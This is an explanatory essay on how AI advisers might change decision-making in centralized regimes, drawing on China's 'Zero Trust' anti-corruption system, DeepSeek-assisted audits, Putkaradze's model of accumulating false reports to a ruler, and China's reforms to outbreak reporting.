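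"Zero Trust", an anti-corruption AI that helped catch 8,721 officials, is often cited as an example of a regime dropping an AI system because it was too effective. The main source is a 2019 South China Morning Post article by Stephen Chen. Unnamed researchers on the project told the newspaper that Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, had stopped using the system. One said the governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". None of the local authorities replied to the newspaper.

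The article doesn't establish why they stopped using the system. Corrupt officials had an obvious motive, but others objected that it was hard to get a good explanation from the system of how it had reached a conclusion, and that no law gave a computer the right to search sensitive databases. At least two places were still using it, including Ningxiang, where a discipline official confirmed that his agency was "under enormous pressure". Most of the officials the system caught had kept their jobs and received only a warning or a minor punishment.

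The decisions to switch off "Zero Trust" were also local. The central leadership gains from catching corrupt county officials, while the county's leaders risk being caught themselves. According to Yang Zekun, the party's central anti-corruption body still wants more such technology. The case therefore shows that officials may disable a system that watches them, not that China's rulers dislike accurate information. The rulers might respond differently to a system that investigated their own families or tested their own policies.

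Direct evidence about decisions made on AI advice in centralized regimes is scarce. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes one case from Suihua, a city in northeastern China. Inspectors there used DeepSeek to analyse old-age subsidies in March 2025 and found payments to three people who had died, which led them to a wider corruption network. RSIS also describes a case in which DeepSeek took 72 hours to trace bribes through 20 shell companies, which would have taken investigators three months.

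In both cases, the model helped officials find something they could then check, as the panel did with the elevator tender in Hefei. No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to document both a national leadership choosing a major policy on an AI system's advice and the outcome. Evidence about larger decisions therefore has to come from history and theory.

### A mathematical model of growing deception

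The mathematician Vakhtang Putkaradze built a model of how lies to a ruler might accumulate. His paper, Putkaradze's *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2023, revised 2024), takes its title from Wintrobe's idea. It follows a ruler who wants to keep something, such as grain production, on a planned path. The equations are

d*v* = *α*(−*v* + *e*)d*t* + *σ*d*W*

d*e* = −*k* *g*(*e*, *v*)d*t*.

The variable *v* is actual production minus planned production, so −10 means a shortfall of 10. The advisers' misrepresentation is *e*, and the ruler sees *v* − *e*. If *v* is −10 and *e* is −8, he thinks the shortfall is only 2. He corrects the gap he sees at a speed set by *α*. The term *σ*d*W* adds random shocks, such as bad weather.

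The function *g* determines how the lies grow, and *k* sets the overall speed. When the lies are small, *g* roughly equals the gap, so advisers lie more when things go badly. Growth slows as the lies get larger, because advisers need to remain believable. In the main version, *g* is never negative, so the lies never shrink. An adviser who suddenly told the truth would have to explain why the figures had become so much worse.

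The table shows a simplified calculation with Putkaradze's values, *α* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.05 per month. It leaves out the shocks and assumes the lies grow without slowing.

| Months in power | Actual production | What the ruler sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 below plan | 10 below plan |
| 6 | 1.1 below | On plan |
| 12 | 1.3 below | 0.1 above |
| 36 | 3.9 below | 0.4 above |
| 60 | 11.4 below | 1.0 above |

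The ruler does well at first because his advisers haven't built up many lies yet. After five years, the shortfall is larger than when he took power, but he thinks he is slightly ahead of the plan. A ruler who started above the plan could stay on course indefinitely if there were no shocks, but shocks soon push production below the plan and the lies begin to grow.

An AI adviser trained only on the reports would have the same figures as the ruler, so it would change nothing. If it instead had the actual production figures, and the ruler gave its estimate and the official reports equal weight, the shortfall would still grow, but it would take about 29 months to double instead of 15. If he relied on the accurate estimate alone, the false reports would no longer affect his decisions, and only the random shocks would disturb production.

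Putkaradze compared the model with Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. He treated the official figures as the plan and the amount by which Western estimates fell below them as the shortfall. He kept his chosen values for *α* and *k* and fitted the model's other parameters to the data. The resulting curve follows the widening shortfall reasonably well.

This is weak evidence for the model. It comes from one product in one country, and Putkaradze fitted the curve to the same data he used to judge it. Other explanations for a widening gap could fit about as well. The data also measure how far the official figures differed from outside estimates, not what Stalin believed. The value of *k* is a rough guess. It rests on the assumption that errors grow a hundredfold in eight years, which Putkaradze based on the tendency of democracies to change leaders after eight to ten years.

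The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that lies never shrink. Putkaradze finds that the system becomes more stable if advisers can sometimes correct themselves, and China's reversal in 1961 shows that a regime can abandon false figures without changing its ruler. The model is more useful for showing how early success can hide a growing problem than for predicting when a particular government will fail.

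### What makes a false report costly

The damage depends partly on how many people one decision affects. Suppose 25 provinces plan their own harvests, and each typically errs by 10 percentage points. If the provinces are the same size and their errors are independent, the national error will typically be 2 points. If they all follow one central model that is wrong by 10 points, the national error will be 10 points. Replacing many provincial planners with a single AI adviser can therefore increase the risk of a national disaster, even if the adviser is somewhat more accurate than each of them.

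People can't correct a mistake until they notice it. Meng and colleagues report that communal kitchens in China served large meals after the 1959 harvest and then suddenly ran out of food. In an epidemic, a short delay can be just as harmful. If infections double every week, waiting three weeks means eight times as many cases. Forecasts are especially valuable when results take a long time to appear, but a ruler then has to act before he can know whether they are right.

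Local officials can reduce the damage if they are free to depart from a bad order. During the famine, provincial officials took grain from local stores and gave it to villages, often without telling the central government. This saved lives but also helped to hide the famine. An AI system that tracked every grain store would have revealed the withdrawals. Leaders who understood the reason for them could have sent help a year earlier, but if they still believed the harvest reports, they might have treated the withdrawals as theft and stopped them. The government was already running campaigns against peasants who hid grain.

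Someone has to be able to report failure safely. China has changed its rules on this since the Wuhan outbreak, with a revised infectious disease law that took effect in September 2025 and a public health emergency law that followed in November. Dali Yang explains that the reforms protect people who report outbreaks from liability and allow officials to act before identifying a disease. A newer warning system combines hospital reports with signals from digital platforms, and since February 2026 the first person to report a major outbreak can receive a reward.

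These changes could give an AI adviser the early reports it would have lacked in December 2019, but they haven't yet faced a comparable test. Provincial authorities run many of the hotlines and websites that receive the public's tips, so a warning may still go first to the officials it would embarrass.
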